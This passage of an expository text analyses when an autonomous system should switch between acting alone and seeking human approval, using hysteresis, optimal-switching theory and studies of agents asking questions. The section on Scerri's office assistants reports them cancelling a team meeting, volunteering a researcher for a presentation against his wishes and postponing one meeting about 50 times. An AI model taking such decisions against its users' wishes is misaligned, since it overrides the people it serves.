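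The one-step rule falls furthest short of the best policy at moderate switching costs. For a car that starts alone, the gap is largest when a switch costs just over 1, where the rule first stops the car from asking. The car's cost is then 1.5 per step, when it could be 1.1. The gap shrinks to zero as the cost approaches 5 per switch, where never asking is best. On the changeable road with r = 0.5, a switch that costs 1.5 isn't worth making, so the one-step rule happens to be right there.

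A planner avoids this error if its state has the previous level of autonomy and it solves the Bellman equation, because the value of the next state then includes the later savings.

### Hysteresis

In the road example the risk jumps between two values. Suppose instead that acting alone carries the same expected cost *x* on every step, and that *n* steps remain. A car that is acting alone should start asking if *n* steps of approval and one switch cost less than *n* steps alone. A car that is asking should stop if the reverse holds. With $c_{in}$ as the cost of entering approval and $c_{out}$ as the cost of leaving it, the thresholds are

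$$\text{start asking if } x>m+\frac{c_{in}}{n},\qquad \text{stop asking if } x<m-\frac{c_{out}}{n}$$

Between the two thresholds, the car should stay at its current level. The best choice therefore depends on the current level, which is called hysteresis. Similarly, a thermostat might turn the heating on at 19 degrees and off at 21, so that the boiler doesn't start and stop every minute.

With m = 2 and a cost of 3 for each switch, the thresholds depend on the remaining steps as follows.

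| Steps left | Start asking above | Stop asking below |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.03 | 1.97 |
| 10 | 2.3 | 1.7 |
| 3 | 3 | 1 |
| 1 | 5 | −1 |

The band widens towards the end of the trip because fewer steps remain in which to recover the cost of a switch. On the last step, a car that is asking for approval should keep asking even if the risk has fallen to zero, because approval costs 2 and switching away from it costs 3.

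The width of the band is always K/n. Changing how the cost is split between entering and leaving only moves the band up or down. For ten steps, the band runs from 2 to 2.6 if the whole cost of 6 falls on entering, and from 1.4 to 2 if it all falls on leaving. This difference disappears on a long trip, which agrees with the earlier result that only the cost of a round trip matters in the long run.

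*LazyDAgger* (Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2021) builds a band of this kind into a method for training robots. The robot learns a task by imitation, and a human supervisor takes control when it is likely to go wrong. The supervisor's burden is the time spent acting plus *L* time units for each change of control. Ten takeovers of two actions each add up to 20*L* + 20 units, while two takeovers of ten actions each add up to 4*L* + 20.

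An earlier method, SafeDAgger, uses a single threshold. A classifier predicts whether the robot's action would differ from the supervisor's by more than a set amount, and control switches whenever the prediction changes. LazyDAgger gives the supervisor control at that threshold but returns it to the robot only when the difference has fallen below a second, lower threshold. During an intervention, it measures the difference instead of predicting it, because the supervisor's actions are available.

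In three simulated tasks, where the supervisor was another program, LazyDAgger made 60% fewer changes of control on average than SafeDAgger while performing the tasks as well as the best earlier methods. In trials with a real robot handling fabric, it again made 60% fewer changes and succeeded more often. These results can't all be attributed to the band, because LazyDAgger also adds random noise to the supervisor's actions so that the robot sees more varied situations.

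In a simulation of cloth smoothing, LazyDAgger needed fewer changes of control than SafeDAgger but more supervisor actions, much as the car with h = 6 asks more often in order to switch less. Whether this reduces the supervisor's burden depends on *L*, so Hoque and colleagues report a cutoff latency, the value of *L* above which LazyDAgger burdens the supervisor less than SafeDAgger. For example, if a method saved 10 changes of control and added 30 actions, the cutoff would be 3. LazyDAgger itself doesn't use *L*, though, and someone has to tune its two thresholds.

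*Principled Authority Switching for Shared Autonomy in Human-Robot Teams* (Banik and Hovakimyan, 2026) derives the thresholds for switching control from the takeover costs. In its model, a person and a machine take turns controlling one vehicle, and each has a takeover cost. Let *G* be the amount by which machine control would cost more than human control from the next step on. If the person is in control, both sides have to agree to a handover and both takeover costs apply, so the person should hand over only when *G* is negative and machine control would save at least the sum of the two costs. If the machine is in control, the person can try to override it, but the attempt succeeds only with probability *p*. The person should try once *G* reaches *H*/*p*, where *H* is the person's takeover cost.

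With both takeover costs at 1 and *p* = 0.8, a machine in control keeps it until *G* reaches 1.25, and a person in control keeps it until *G* falls to −2. If *p* drops to 0.5, the upper threshold rises to 2, because the benefit must be larger to justify the same effort when an override is less reliable. Here the person's attentiveness affects only one edge of the band. A single penalty per switch could not reproduce this effect.

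In a test on holding a quadrotor drone at a set altitude, this policy had a lower cost than permanent human control or permanent autonomy. That is a weak test, because an optimal switching policy can always stay with one controller, so it can't do worse than either in its own model. Banik and Hovakimyan leave measuring *p* in real operators to later work.

### When the risk keeps changing

The thresholds above assume that the risk stays constant. If it varies randomly, the system has a reason to wait even when switching would be worthwhile if the risk stayed at its present level, because the risk may soon move back and the system would then incur the switching cost again.

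Economists found this effect in firms that enter and leave a market. An idle firm can pay a one-off cost to start producing, and an active firm can pay another to stop. Dixit (1989), in *Entry and Exit Decisions under Uncertainty*, works out the best policy when the product's price follows a random walk. The firm should enter only when the price rises to one trigger, which is above its variable cost plus the interest on the entry cost, and leave only when the price falls to a second trigger, which is below its variable cost minus the interest on the exit cost.

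A car that asks for approval is like an active firm. The risk that approval removes corresponds to the price, *m* to the variable cost of producing, and the two switching costs to the costs of entry and exit. Instead of dividing a switching cost by *n*, we multiply it by the interest rate. At 10% per step, a single payment of 3 is equivalent to paying 0.3 per step forever, so with constant risk the car would start asking above 2.3 and stop below 1.7, as it did with ten steps left. When the price moves randomly, as in Dixit's model, the trigger for starting is above 2.3 and the trigger for stopping is below 1.7.

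A symmetrical version of the problem shows how far outside. Let the risk *x* change at random with standard deviation σ per step, let each switch cost *c*, and let *i* be the interest rate. Write D(x) for the amount the system saves from now on by being in approval already instead of acting alone. While it is best not to switch, D satisfies

$$i\,D(x)=(x-m)+\frac{\sigma^2}{2}D''(x)$$

The left side is the interest on the advantage. The right side is the saving in the present step plus the expected change in the advantage as the risk moves. At the upper threshold the advantage of approval equals the price of entering it, so D = c, and at the lower threshold D = −c. The slope of D must also be zero at both thresholds, a condition that mathematicians call smooth fit. If there were a kink, moving the threshold slightly would lower the cost. The solution has thresholds at m + u and m − u, where

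$$u-\frac{\tanh(ku)}{k}=i\,c,\qquad k=\frac{\sqrt{2i}}{\sigma}$$

Because tanh is positive for any positive *u*, *u* must be greater than *ic*, the value *u* takes when risk is constant. With i = 0.1, m = 2 and a risk that typically moves by 0.1 per step, the bands are as follows.

| Cost per switch | Band with constant risk | Band with moving risk |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.70 to 2.30 | 1.48 to 2.52 |
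| 0.3 | 1.97 to 2.03 | 1.82 to 2.18 |

Cutting the switching cost to a tenth narrows the band for constant risk to a tenth of its width, but narrows the band for fluctuating risk only to about a third. Dixit's numerical solutions for firms also show significant hysteresis even when entry and exit costs are small. A designer who sets thresholds by spreading the switching cost over the remaining steps will therefore make the band too narrow if the risk fluctuates, and the error is proportionally largest when the switching cost is small.

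Real firms do seem to wait. Dixit (1992), in *Investment and Hysteresis*, observes that they don't invest until the price is well above their long-run average cost, and that they can absorb losses for long periods before closing. An outsider could mistake this for stubbornness or poor judgment, and could make the same mistake about a car that keeps asking for approval after the road has become a little safer.

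Waiting has no such value in the road example, although the risk there also changes. Every hard step has the same prospects, so the decision is the same on the first hard step as on the fifth. Waiting helps when the risk can hover near the threshold, as it would for a car whose estimate of the danger rises and falls with each sensor reading.

### When it is best never to switch

These problems belong to a branch of mathematics called optimal switching. *A Direct Method for Solving Optimal Switching Problems of One-Dimensional Diffusions* (2007) describes a system whose state moves at random, in a way that depends on whether the system is open or closed. The controller chooses when to switch between the two, and each switch has a cost that can depend on the state at that moment, much as the cost of autonomy μ can depend on the state of the road.

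Xia and Yao (2026), in *Optimal Two-Mode Switching with Setup Costs for a Controlled Ornstein–Uhlenbeck Process*, give a complete list of the best policies for one such problem. A business can run in a low or a high mode. Its state, such as customer goodwill, fluctuates but tends to return to a level that is higher in the high mode. Revenue is proportional to the state when the state is positive. The high mode costs more to run, and each direction of switching has its own fixed cost.

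Let *J* be the extra discounted profit from running in the high mode forever instead of the low mode forever. *J* grows with the state but stays between two limits. When the state is very low, the high mode gains no revenue for a long time, so *J* approaches minus the total running cost. When the state is very high, *J* approaches the gain from the higher level, minus the same cost. The best policy depends on how these limits compare with the cost of switching up and with the negative of the cost of switching down.

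| Range of J | Best policy |
|---|---|
| All below minus the cost of switching down | Low mode for good, after one switch at the start if necessary |
| Crosses minus the cost of switching down, never exceeds the cost of switching up | Switch down once the state is low enough, never up |
| Lies between the two | Keep the starting mode for good |
| Extends beyond both | Switch down at a low threshold and up at a high one |
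| Never falls below minus the cost of switching down, exceeds the cost of switching up | Switch up once the state is high enough, never down |

The car that follows the road uses the policy with two thresholds, and the cars that switch once and never again use the one-way policies. No car in the road example keeps its starting level forever, because over an endless drive without discounting, the benefit of a single switch to the better level always outweighs the switching cost. With discounting, or on a short trip, it may not. Two identical cars that start at different levels could then both be right to stay at those levels for the whole journey.

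The table sorts the policies by *J*, but the thresholds lie further out. With one-way switching down, Xia and Yao show that *J* at the best threshold is strictly below minus the cost of switching. The business therefore waits in some states where an immediate, permanent switch would already make a net profit. Dixit found the same value of waiting, but in Xia and Yao's model the choice of mode also affects how the state develops. The level of autonomy can also affect the state, for example if a driver who takes over steers towards a quieter road.

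The break-even cost has a counterpart in a problem with a definite end. Dalang and Vinckenbosch (2012), in *Optimal expulsion and optimal confinement of a Brownian particle*, consider a particle that moves at random between 0 and 1. A player wants it out as soon as possible and can push it up or down with a constant force, but each change of direction adds a penalty of *c* units of time. The player should never change direction if *c* is above a critical value. This value is the most time that a free change of direction could save at any position, if the player then kept the new direction until the particle got out.

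With a force that moves the particle by 1 per unit of time on average, the formula gives a critical penalty of about 0.058. Changing from pushing up to pushing down is most useful about 0.21 from the bottom, where it cuts the expected exit time from 0.186 to 0.127. The critical penalty tends to zero both for very weak forces, which make little difference in either direction, and for very strong ones, which expel the particle almost at once whichever way they push. In the road example, the break-even *K* for a given *h* has a similar peak, when approval costs half of *h*. The car may as well always ask if approval costs almost nothing, and never ask if it costs nearly as much as the harm it prevents.

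When the penalty is below the critical value, a player who is pushing up should switch to pushing down only when the particle is within a certain interval in the lower half. Above that interval, the particle may still leave quickly at the top. Below it, the particle is so close to the bottom that it will probably leave there by chance, despite the upward force. Similarly, when a car is near the end of a hard stretch, staying at the wrong level of autonomy for the last few steps can be better than switching.

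### Why levels can't have separate scores

The best policy can be complicated, so it would be convenient to give each level a score and always use the level with the highest score. Economists and statisticians have studied this idea in bandit problems, where a player chooses repeatedly among several arms, like those of slot machines. Each arm has a state that affects what it pays and changes only when the player uses it. Gittins and Jones proved in 1974 that a score of this kind gives the best policy if there are no switching costs and discounting is constant over an endless horizon. This score, called the Gittins index, depends only on the arm itself and the discount rate. It is the smallest lump sum a player would accept to stop using the arm.

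Banks and Sundaram (1994), in *Switching Costs and the Gittins Index*, prove that no index gives the best policy in every bandit problem with switching costs, even if every switch in every problem has the same fixed, non-zero cost. The result holds even when the index can depend on whether the arm is the one in use. An index that ignored this would plainly fail, because if two arms are otherwise identical, the one in use is better, since the player can use it without a switching cost.

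The reason is that leaving an arm has a further expected cost if the player might return to it. The arm's index should include this cost, but the chance of a return depends on the other arms, which an index cannot take into account.

Their counterexample has a discount factor of one half and a switching cost of one half. An arm in state *x* pays *x* now, and afterwards pays either 1 at every step, with probability *x*, or nothing. The player is using an arm with x = 3/17 (about 0.176), and the other arm has x = 0.54. Moving at once is worth −0.5 + 0.54 + 0.54 = 0.58. Staying for one more step, and moving only if the present arm fails, is worth about 0.176 + 0.176 + 0.824 × 0.29 = 0.592, so the player should stay. But an index that gives the right answer in simpler problems, where one arm pays a fixed amount, would have to value the arm in use at 0.300 and the other at 0.302, so a player following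 it would wrongly move.

Levels of autonomy aren't arms in this strict sense, because the road keeps changing whichever level the car uses. The theorem therefore doesn't cover the road example, but the reasoning behind it still applies. For example, with h = 6, r = 0.9 and a cost of 12 per switch, a car that is asking might reach an easy stretch where acting alone will save 20 on average. If the drive ends with that stretch, the car should switch, because it incurs only the cost of 12 for leaving approval. If a hard stretch follows, the car will have to switch back, which brings the total cost to 24, so it should keep asking. The approval level and the easy road are the same in both cases, so no score based only on the level's present state could give both answers.

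Banks and Sundaram contrast their problem with one that Weitzman solved in 1979, which does have an optimal index. In Weitzman's problem, the switching cost applies only the first time the player uses each arm. Briefing a driver once at the start of a trip is a cost of this kind. If the driver has to work out the traffic again at every handover, the cost recurs and rules out an optimal index.

In 1996, Asawa and Teneketzis gave each state of an arm two scores, one for continuing with the arm and one for switching to it. According to *A Faster Index Algorithm and a Computational Study for Bandits*, these scores only partly describe the best policy. Asawa and Teneketzis's method for computing both scores turns an arm with *n* states into one with 2*n*, because it records whether the arm is in use, and takes eight times as many operations as computing the continuation score alone. A competence-aware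 system's state space grows for the same reason when it stores the previous level. That larger model avoids the problem with indices because its planner compares whole sequences of levels on the same road and can include the cost of switching back wherever that is likely.

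## When should a system ask, and when should it act or look for the answer itself?

In the road example, asking for approval had a fixed cost and always prevented the harm on a hard step. Real questions vary on both counts, and some never get an answer. A question is worth the expected loss it prevents, less the cost of the interruption, the person's time in answering, and the delay while the system waits. Let *f* be the cost of the interruption, η the cost of answering, *w* the cost of each step of delay, and *d* the expected wait in steps. The net value of a question is then

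$$\min_a \mathbb{E}[L(a)]-\mathbb{E}\big[\min_a L(a)\big]-(f+\eta+w\,d)$$

where L(a) is the loss from action *a*. The first term is the expected loss from the best action without the answer. The second is the average loss if the system learns the answer before it chooses.

Suppose a software agent is buying parts for a manager and doesn't know whether the order is urgent. A slow supplier charges 10 less than a fast one, but late parts cost 50 if the order is urgent. The table gives the loss that an answer would prevent.

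| Chance that the order is urgent | Best guess | Loss without asking | Loss with the answer | Loss prevented |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | Slow | 2.5 | 0.5 | 2 |
| 20% | Either | 10 | 2 | 8 |
| 30% | Fast | 10 | 3 | 7 |
| 50% | Fast | 10 | 5 | 5 |

If the interruption costs 1, the answer 2 and the wait 2, the agent should ask at 20% and 30% but not at 5%, and asking breaks even at 50%. The agent is most uncertain at 50%, but the question is worth most at 20%, where the two suppliers are equally good choices. A rule based only on uncertainty would rank the question highest at 50%. Scerri and colleagues describe an earlier method that gave up control whenever uncertainty was high, and others that did so whenever a mistake could cause serious harm.

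### Approval, information and control

The agent could ask the manager to approve an order, to say how soon the parts must arrive, or to place the order personally.

Requiring approval protects against mistakes the agent doesn't suspect, because the manager sees every order before it goes out. But the agent learns little from a refusal. If four suppliers are equally likely to be the right one, an agent that proposes them one at a time needs 2.5 requests on average, while asking about the delivery date could settle the choice with one question.

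The agent can ask for the delivery date only if it has noticed that the date is missing. It still makes the decision itself, so a request for information isn't one of the four levels of autonomy. If the agent hands over control instead, it doesn't need to know what is missing, but the manager also has to compare the quotes. Of these requests, only the one for information has an obvious substitute, since the agent may be able to find the delivery date in the records of earlier orders.

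### When the person may not answer

Handing a decision to a person achieves nothing if the person doesn't make it. Scerri and colleagues found this with their software office assistants, which had to tell the other people at a meeting whether a user would attend. The first version learned from examples when to leave that decision to the user, and then waited indefinitely for a reply. When none came, the other people waited needlessly in the meeting room.

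The researchers then added a five-minute limit, after which the assistant made the decision itself. That version cancelled the group's weekly research meeting because time ran out. It also volunteered one of the researchers for a presentation he didn't want to give. Another assistant postponed a single meeting almost 50 times, by five minutes each time.

A small calculation shows why both versions failed. Scerri and colleagues estimated that users took five minutes on average to reply at their workstations and an hour on a handheld device. They treated the chance of a reply in the next minute as constant, however long the assistant had already waited. Suppose the user's decision is worth 10 more than the assistant's, and each minute of waiting subtracts 1. Compared with an assistant that decides at once, the two versions gain or lose the following amounts.

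| Average time to reply | Wait indefinitely | Take the decision back after 5 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | +5 | +3.2 |
| 60 minutes | −50 | −4.0 |

The assistant should wait as long as necessary when the user is at a desk and decide for itself when the user is out, but neither version could do both.

The assistant should wait indefinitely at the desk only because each minute of waiting loses the same amount. In a real meeting room, the loss per minute rises as people gather. Another minute brings roughly a one-in-five chance of gaining 10, which is worth 2, so the assistant should take the decision back once a minute of waiting loses more than 2. Scerri and colleagues prove more generally that the assistant should eventually take back control if, at some point, the expected loss from further waiting exceeds the difference in quality between the two decisions.

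Their solution was to plan a sequence of transfers in advance, which they call a transfer-of-control strategy. An assistant might ask the user, postpone the meeting if there is no reply, ask again, and finally decide for itself. Postponing disrupts other people's schedules, so it is worthwhile only if it reduces the expected harm from waiting by more than the harm it causes. It helps most when the user is moderately likely to reply. A user who takes two days on average has about a 0.5% chance of replying within an extra 15 minutes, and a user who replies within seconds would have replied without the extra time.

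Scerri and colleagues prove that any number of postponements can be best, depending on the problem. Their office system gave a fourth postponement of the same meeting an infinite penalty, which ruled out a repeat of the 50 small delays.

In experiments with an assistant that could change a team's arrangements, the assistant made more decisions alone when the penalty for a change was either very small or very large. A likely reason is that the assistant can make a change without consulting anyone when the penalty is small, and can't use a change to gain time for a reply when the penalty is very large. Between these extremes, the delay is worth the penalty because it lets the user decide.

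Ten people used the planning version between June and December 2000, and it monitored nearly 700 meetings. Most users had about half of their meetings postponed, and the assistants usually made at least half of those postponements without the user. These figures show how people and assistants divided the decisions, but not how good the decisions were.

### Search, work or ask

If the user didn't reply, the office assistant had to decide using what it knew. Many newer agents can also search for the missing information. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) models an agent that is handling a purchase but doesn't know one requirement, such as the longest acceptable delivery time.

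In each period the agent can search earlier records or do a unit of work, such as comparing prices, that doesn't depend on the missing requirement. It can also submit a question to the manager, who is available only in some periods. Until the manager answers, the question stays pending and the agent can keep working or searching. It withdraws the question if it finds the answer first.

| Symbol | What the cost is for | Value in the example |
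|---|---|---|
| w | Each period until the task is finished | 1 |
| c | Each search | 0.1 |
| f | Submitting a question | Varies |
| η | The manager's answer | 1 |

Submitting and answering have separate fees because a question that the agent withdraws has already interrupted the manager but takes no time to answer.

The records contain the requirement with probability *p*. If they do, each search finds it with probability α. The agent can't tell a requirement that is absent from one it has overlooked, so each failure makes it less optimistic. After *k* failures, the next search succeeds with probability

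$$q(k)=\frac{p\,\alpha(1-\alpha)^k}{1-p+p(1-\alpha)^k}$$

With p = 0.6 and α = 0.5, this is 30% for the first search, 14% for the third and 2% for the sixth.

Wang and colleagues prove that an agent needs just two thresholds once it has finished its independent work and can only search or wait. The asking threshold is the number of failed searches after which it should submit a question. The search threshold is the number after which it should stop searching while a question is pending.

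With a question pending and the manager unavailable, another search is worthwhile if

$$q(k)(\eta+w\,d)>c$$

because a success saves the manager's answer and the expected wait. If the manager is available half the time, *d* is 2 and a success saves 3. The fifth search is then worth 0.13, which is more than its cost of 0.1, and the sixth is worth 0.07. The agent should therefore stop after five failures. The submission fee doesn't appear in this condition because the agent has already incurred it.

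The asking threshold does depend on that fee, as the table shows.

| Submission fee f | Failed searches before asking |
|---|---|
| Up to 1.60 | 0 |
| 1.60 to 3.06 | 1 |
| 3.06 to 5.96 | 2 |
| 5.96 to 11.72 | 3 |
| 11.72 to 23.00 | 4 |
| 23.00 to 46.13 | 5 |
| 46.13 to 93.07 | 6 |

The first boundary is the value of *f* at which asking now and searching first have the same expected cost. Asking now costs *f* plus an expected 2.48 from then on. Searching first costs 1.1 for the search and the period it takes, plus *f* and an expected 2.66 in the 70% of cases where the search fails. That comes to 2.96 + 0.7*f*, which equals *f* + 2.48 when *f* is 1.60.

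If the submission fee is small, the agent should ask at once and search while it waits. If the fee is 60, it should make a sixth search before asking. That search has a 2.2% chance of success, so it saves 1.34 in fees on average, more than the 1.1 that the search and the extra period cost. If the agent has already asked, it should not make the sixth search. The best choice after five failed searches therefore depends on whether a question is already pending. This is hysteresis again, with the submission fee as the switching cost.

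### Why an agent with more to do may ask sooner

Wang and colleagues show that an agent can have more reason to ask when it has useful work left, even though it could do that work instead. In their example, one search is enough to establish whether the records contain the requirement, and there is a 50% chance that they do. The manager is again available half the time, and every cost is 1 except the cost of a search, which is 0.1.

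| Independent work left | Expected cost of searching first | Expected cost of asking at once |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.10 | 3.30 |
| One unit | 3.60 | 3.55 |

The unit of work adds 0.5 to the cost of searching first, because half the time the search succeeds and the work remains to be done. It adds only 0.25 to the cost of asking at once, because the agent can often do the work while the manager answers. The extra work therefore makes asking, rather than searching, the best first move. The chance that the manager has to answer also rises, from 50% to 75%.

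This complete reversal can occur only when *p* is in the narrow range between 0.42 and 0.525. The tendency to ask more is much more general. When Wang and colleagues allowed repeated searches, one more unit of work increased the expected number of answers in at least 88% of the settings they examined.

Asking early is worthwhile only because the agent can withdraw the question. In some systems, an agent has to stop searching once it has asked. An agent with one unit of work should then search first, because its expected cost is 3.60 if it does and 4 if it asks at once. Allowing withdrawal reduces the expected cost of asking at once to 3.55, but again raises the chance of an answer from 50% to 75%. Compared with searching first, the agent saves 0.75 in delay and 0.05 in searches, but pays 0.50 more in submission fees and 0.25 more in answer fees.

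That is a small saving for a manager who has to answer 50% more questions. It would disappear if each question carried a penalty of 1.2 instead of 1. A designer who undervalues the manager's time could therefore build a system that asks too early and still looks efficient.

With repeated searches, withdrawal reduced the cost in every setting, by 1.9% to 6.6% on average, and increased the number of answers in 19% to 40% of settings. So the number of questions an agent asks is a poor measure of how well it uses a person's time.

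### Several agents and one person

A manager with several agents can answer only one question at a time, so each answer delays the others, but the other agents can search in the meantime. Wang and colleagues give an example with three tasks, none of which has any independent work left.

| Task | Cost of each period of delay | Chance that a search succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 75% |
| B | 1 | 10% |
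| C | 0.5 | 0% |

The manager is always available, each fee is 0.05 and a search costs 0.01. The total expected costs are as follows.

| Tasks waiting | Answer A first | Answer B first | Answer C first |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 6.100 | 6.135 | – |
| A, B and C | 7.650 | 7.360 | 7.860 |

With only A and B waiting, the manager should answer A first because it is more urgent. B will probably need the next answer, but delaying it does little harm. If C is also waiting, the manager should answer B first, because A's search will probably succeed without help and the manager can then turn straight to C. If the manager answered A first, B's search would probably fail, leaving both B and C waiting.

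A score based on each task alone can't produce both results, because A would need the higher score in one case and B in the other. But such reversals are rare. Among 3,942 random sets of three tasks, the third task reversed the order of the other two in 80 and changed which question the manager should answer first in only 32.

An exact solution has to cover every combination of the tasks' states. A task with two units of work and at most six searches has up to 63 states, so four such tasks have almost 16 million combinations. The Pairwise Coordination Policy of Wang and colleagues avoids this by solving the problem only for single tasks and pairs. For each pair it calculates a price of shared attention,

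$$\Delta_{ij}=V_{ij}-V_i-V_j$$

where $V_i$ is the expected cost of task *i* with a manager to itself, and $V_{ij}$ is the cost of tasks *i* and *j* when they share one. For example, suppose two agents both need an answer and have nothing else to do, and their delays cost 4 and 1 per period. If the manager is available half the time, the less urgent task waits two extra periods on average, so the price is 2.

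The policy estimates the cost of the whole set by adding the single-task and pairwise costs. In each period, it chooses the plan with the lowest sum of immediate and estimated future costs. Four tasks with 63 states each form six pairs, which have fewer than 24,000 state combinations in total. The policy is optimal when at most two requirements are missing. When no search can succeed, its cost is at most twice the optimum.

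Wang and colleagues tested it on 864 synthetic cases with three or four tasks, for which they could also compute the optimum.

| Policy | Mean cost above the optimum | Largest |
|---|---|---|
| Pairwise policy | 0.07% | 1.87% |
| Same method without the pairwise prices | 1.24% | 21.0% |
| Always ask, most urgent task first | 30.9% | 236.2% |
| Search once, then ask | 43.1% | 138.3% |
| Always ask, in random order | 58.8% | 330.9% |

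The pairwise policy costs 18% to 31% less on average than the three simple rules. The method without pairwise prices is nearly as good, so most of that saving comes from weighing search, work and questions properly within each task. The prices matter more as the number of tasks grows, reducing the cost by 2.3% with four tasks and 12.1% with 48. They do so mainly by making agents search more, since a successful search also frees the manager for everyone else.

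The same effect appeared with language-model agents running on OpenAI's gpt-6.1-sol. The agents chose suppliers in sets of four tasks, and a script played the manager. In one setting, the manager was available a quarter of the time and a search cost 1.5. A search had a 24% chance of saving 4.5, so it was worth only 1.08, and a single agent shouldn't have searched. With the pairwise prices, the agents made an average of 3.6 searches per set and asked 3.0 questions instead of 4.0. The cost fell by 11.2% on average, but the saving varied widely across the ten sets, with a standard deviation of 27.2%. When the manager was always available and a search still cost 1.5, the prices made no difference.

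These results assume that every answer is correct, that a successful search always finds the right requirement, and that the agent recognises it. In the supplier test, the agents recognised all 91 successful searches and rejected all 276 sets of documents without the answer, but the researchers had written the documents so that a careful reader could tell them apart.

The model also assumes that the controller has the correct values of *p*, α and the manager's availability. Wang and colleagues tested wrong values on 144 sets of four tasks. The mean cost above the optimum rose from 0.10% to at most 0.74%, but it reached 10.26% in the worst case, where the value used for the manager's availability was too low. With that error, the method without pairwise prices did better.

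Another simplification is that every answer has the same fee, whether the manager has just answered a similar question or has to switch from other work. Real managers may prefer to answer several questions in one sitting, in which case the second question would have a lower fee than the first. Wang and colleagues suggest that agents should then have their questions ready when the session begins.

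### When the answer comes too late

In this model, an agent waiting for an answer can search or do work that will be useful whatever the answer is, but it never acts on a guess. Real agents often act on an assumption, so a late answer can mean redoing work, and the value of the question falls as the agent proceeds.

Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026) measured this decline in *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*. They gave 84 tasks, each with some information removed, to four language models from around the end of 2025. The tasks came from the benchmarks MCP-Atlas (short tasks that use software tools), TheAgentCompany (longer office tasks) and SWE-Bench Pro (repairs to real software). The agents couldn't ask questions. Instead, they received the missing information in a message after 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the number of actions the task normally took with full instructions. For comparison,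 some agents had the full instructions from the start and others never received the missing information. The experiment included more than 6,000 runs.

The table shows how often at least one of three attempts succeeded when the missing information was the goal (such as the required output format) or an input (such as the location of the data).

| Missing information | Full instructions | 10% | 30% | 50% | 70% | 90% | Never supplied |
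|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal, MCP-Atlas | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.50 | 0.44 | 0.39 | 0.39 | 0.40 |
| Input, MCP-Atlas | 0.57 | 0.46 | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.32 | 0.25 | 0.33 |
| Goal, SWE-Bench Pro | 0.83 | 0.86 | 0.81 | 0.67 | 0.81 | 0.71 | 0.46 |
| Input, SWE-Bench Pro | 0.83 | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.75 | 0.63 |

On MCP-Atlas, learning the goal at the 10% point raised the success rate by 0.38, compared with only 0.10 at the 30% point. If success is worth 10, the information is worth 3.8 at the first point and 1.0 at the second, so a question with a total cost of 2 would be worthwhile only at the 10% point.

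Gulati and colleagues attribute the decline to commitment, the share of the agent's actions so far that depend on the missing information. A goal affects almost every action that follows. If the agent is instead missing an input, such as which database table to use, it can explore the database, and what it learns remains useful. Searching before asking is therefore safer when an input is missing than when the goal is.

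The evidence for exact deadlines is weaker. Gulati and colleagues conclude that information supplied after the midpoint is worse than none at all. But on MCP-Atlas, supplying information about goals late gave practically the same results as supplying none, and each figure rests on only 18 combinations of task and model. On SWE-Bench Pro, information helped even when it was supplied at the 90% point. The tasks from TheAgentCompany provide little evidence about timing, because agents succeeded at most 29% of the time even with full instructions.

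In another 300 sessions, three of the models could ask questions at any point, and their instructions warned that information might be missing. GPT-5.2 asked in 52% of its sessions, on average 43% of the way through. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 23%, on average halfway through, and Gemini 3 Flash never asked. When the goal was missing, those questions came far too late. GPT-5.2 asked more often than Claude but completed fewer of its sessions, 3% compared with 11%, although the models also differ in other ways. Newer models have replaced all three, so the way they ask questions may no longer be typical.

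### Asking after a fixed number of failures

A simpler rule is to ask for help after a set number of failures. Wang, He and Lu (2026) used this rule in *Requesting Expert Reasoning* for an agent that plays Minecraft. The agent counts a failure when part of a task takes too many steps, and it asks a person for help after more than three failures in a row.

Ten people with experience of the game each helped the agent through 15 tasks. On hard tasks, the success rate rose from 10% without help to 82%, and the person spent an average of 79 seconds helping on a task that took 21 minutes. The rule for when to ask explains only part of this improvement, because a separate language model also questioned the person and turned the replies into a plan. When the person saw only a log of the agent's actions instead, the agent succeeded 68% of the time under the same rule, and the person spent 310 seconds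 helping.

The researchers also varied the limit on two of the tasks. The agent always succeeded in making a wooden sword with any limit up to five failures, but its success with a stone pickaxe fell sharply once the limit exceeded three. Raising the pickaxe limit from one to three cut the person's share of the total time from nearly 30% to 10%. A limit of three is therefore reasonable for the pickaxe but causes unnecessary interruptions for the sword.

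A count of failures can be a reasonable threshold for asking. Wang, Liu and Wang derive one for an agent with no other work, but theirs changes with the fees, the person's availability and the chance that a search will succeed. Suppose each search has a 50% chance of finding the answer if it exists. After four failures, an agent that was initially 90% sure the answer existed has an 18% chance of finding it on the next search, while one that was 30% sure has a chance of about 1%. It can therefore make sense for the first agent to search again and the second to ask, even though both have failed four times.

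Counting failures also works only if the agent notices them. Gulati and colleagues describe a task in which the user wanted data in a format suitable for a spreadsheet. When nobody specified the format, the models produced a different one. This could happen without any action failing, so the failure count could still be zero when the models delivered the wrong file.

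## What does a switch cost a person, and does the previous level capture it?

The switching costs in the examples so far were all invented. Psychologists measure real ones by having people alternate between two simple tasks, such as judging whether a digit is odd and whether it is larger than five. People typically answer a fraction of a second more slowly, and make more mistakes, just after a change of task than when the task repeats. A driver who takes over from a car has to notice the request, look at the road, decide on a response, and get hands and feet into place, so researchers on automated driving time the whole sequence.

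### Taking over a car

Take-over time runs from the car's request, or from a critical event on the road, until the driver brakes, steers or presses a button. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 studies with 4,556 participants. The studies reported 520 average times for different experimental conditions, and the mean of these was 2.72 seconds. Only five studies used a real car, and almost all the others used a driving simulator.

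Average take-over times ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, partly because drivers take longer when they have more time. In one experiment, people braked for a red stop sign in 0.87 seconds on average. In another, the car gave a 60-second countdown, and people took nearly 20 seconds. In studies that compared a short time budget with a long one, take-overs were 1.35 seconds slower on average with the long one. But a slower take-over isn't necessarily worse. Zhang and colleagues cite an earlier review of eleven studies in which longer time budgets were associated with slower but better take-overs. A designer who used take-over time as the human cost ρ would therefore assign a higher cost to a calm, well-prepared handover than to a panicked one.

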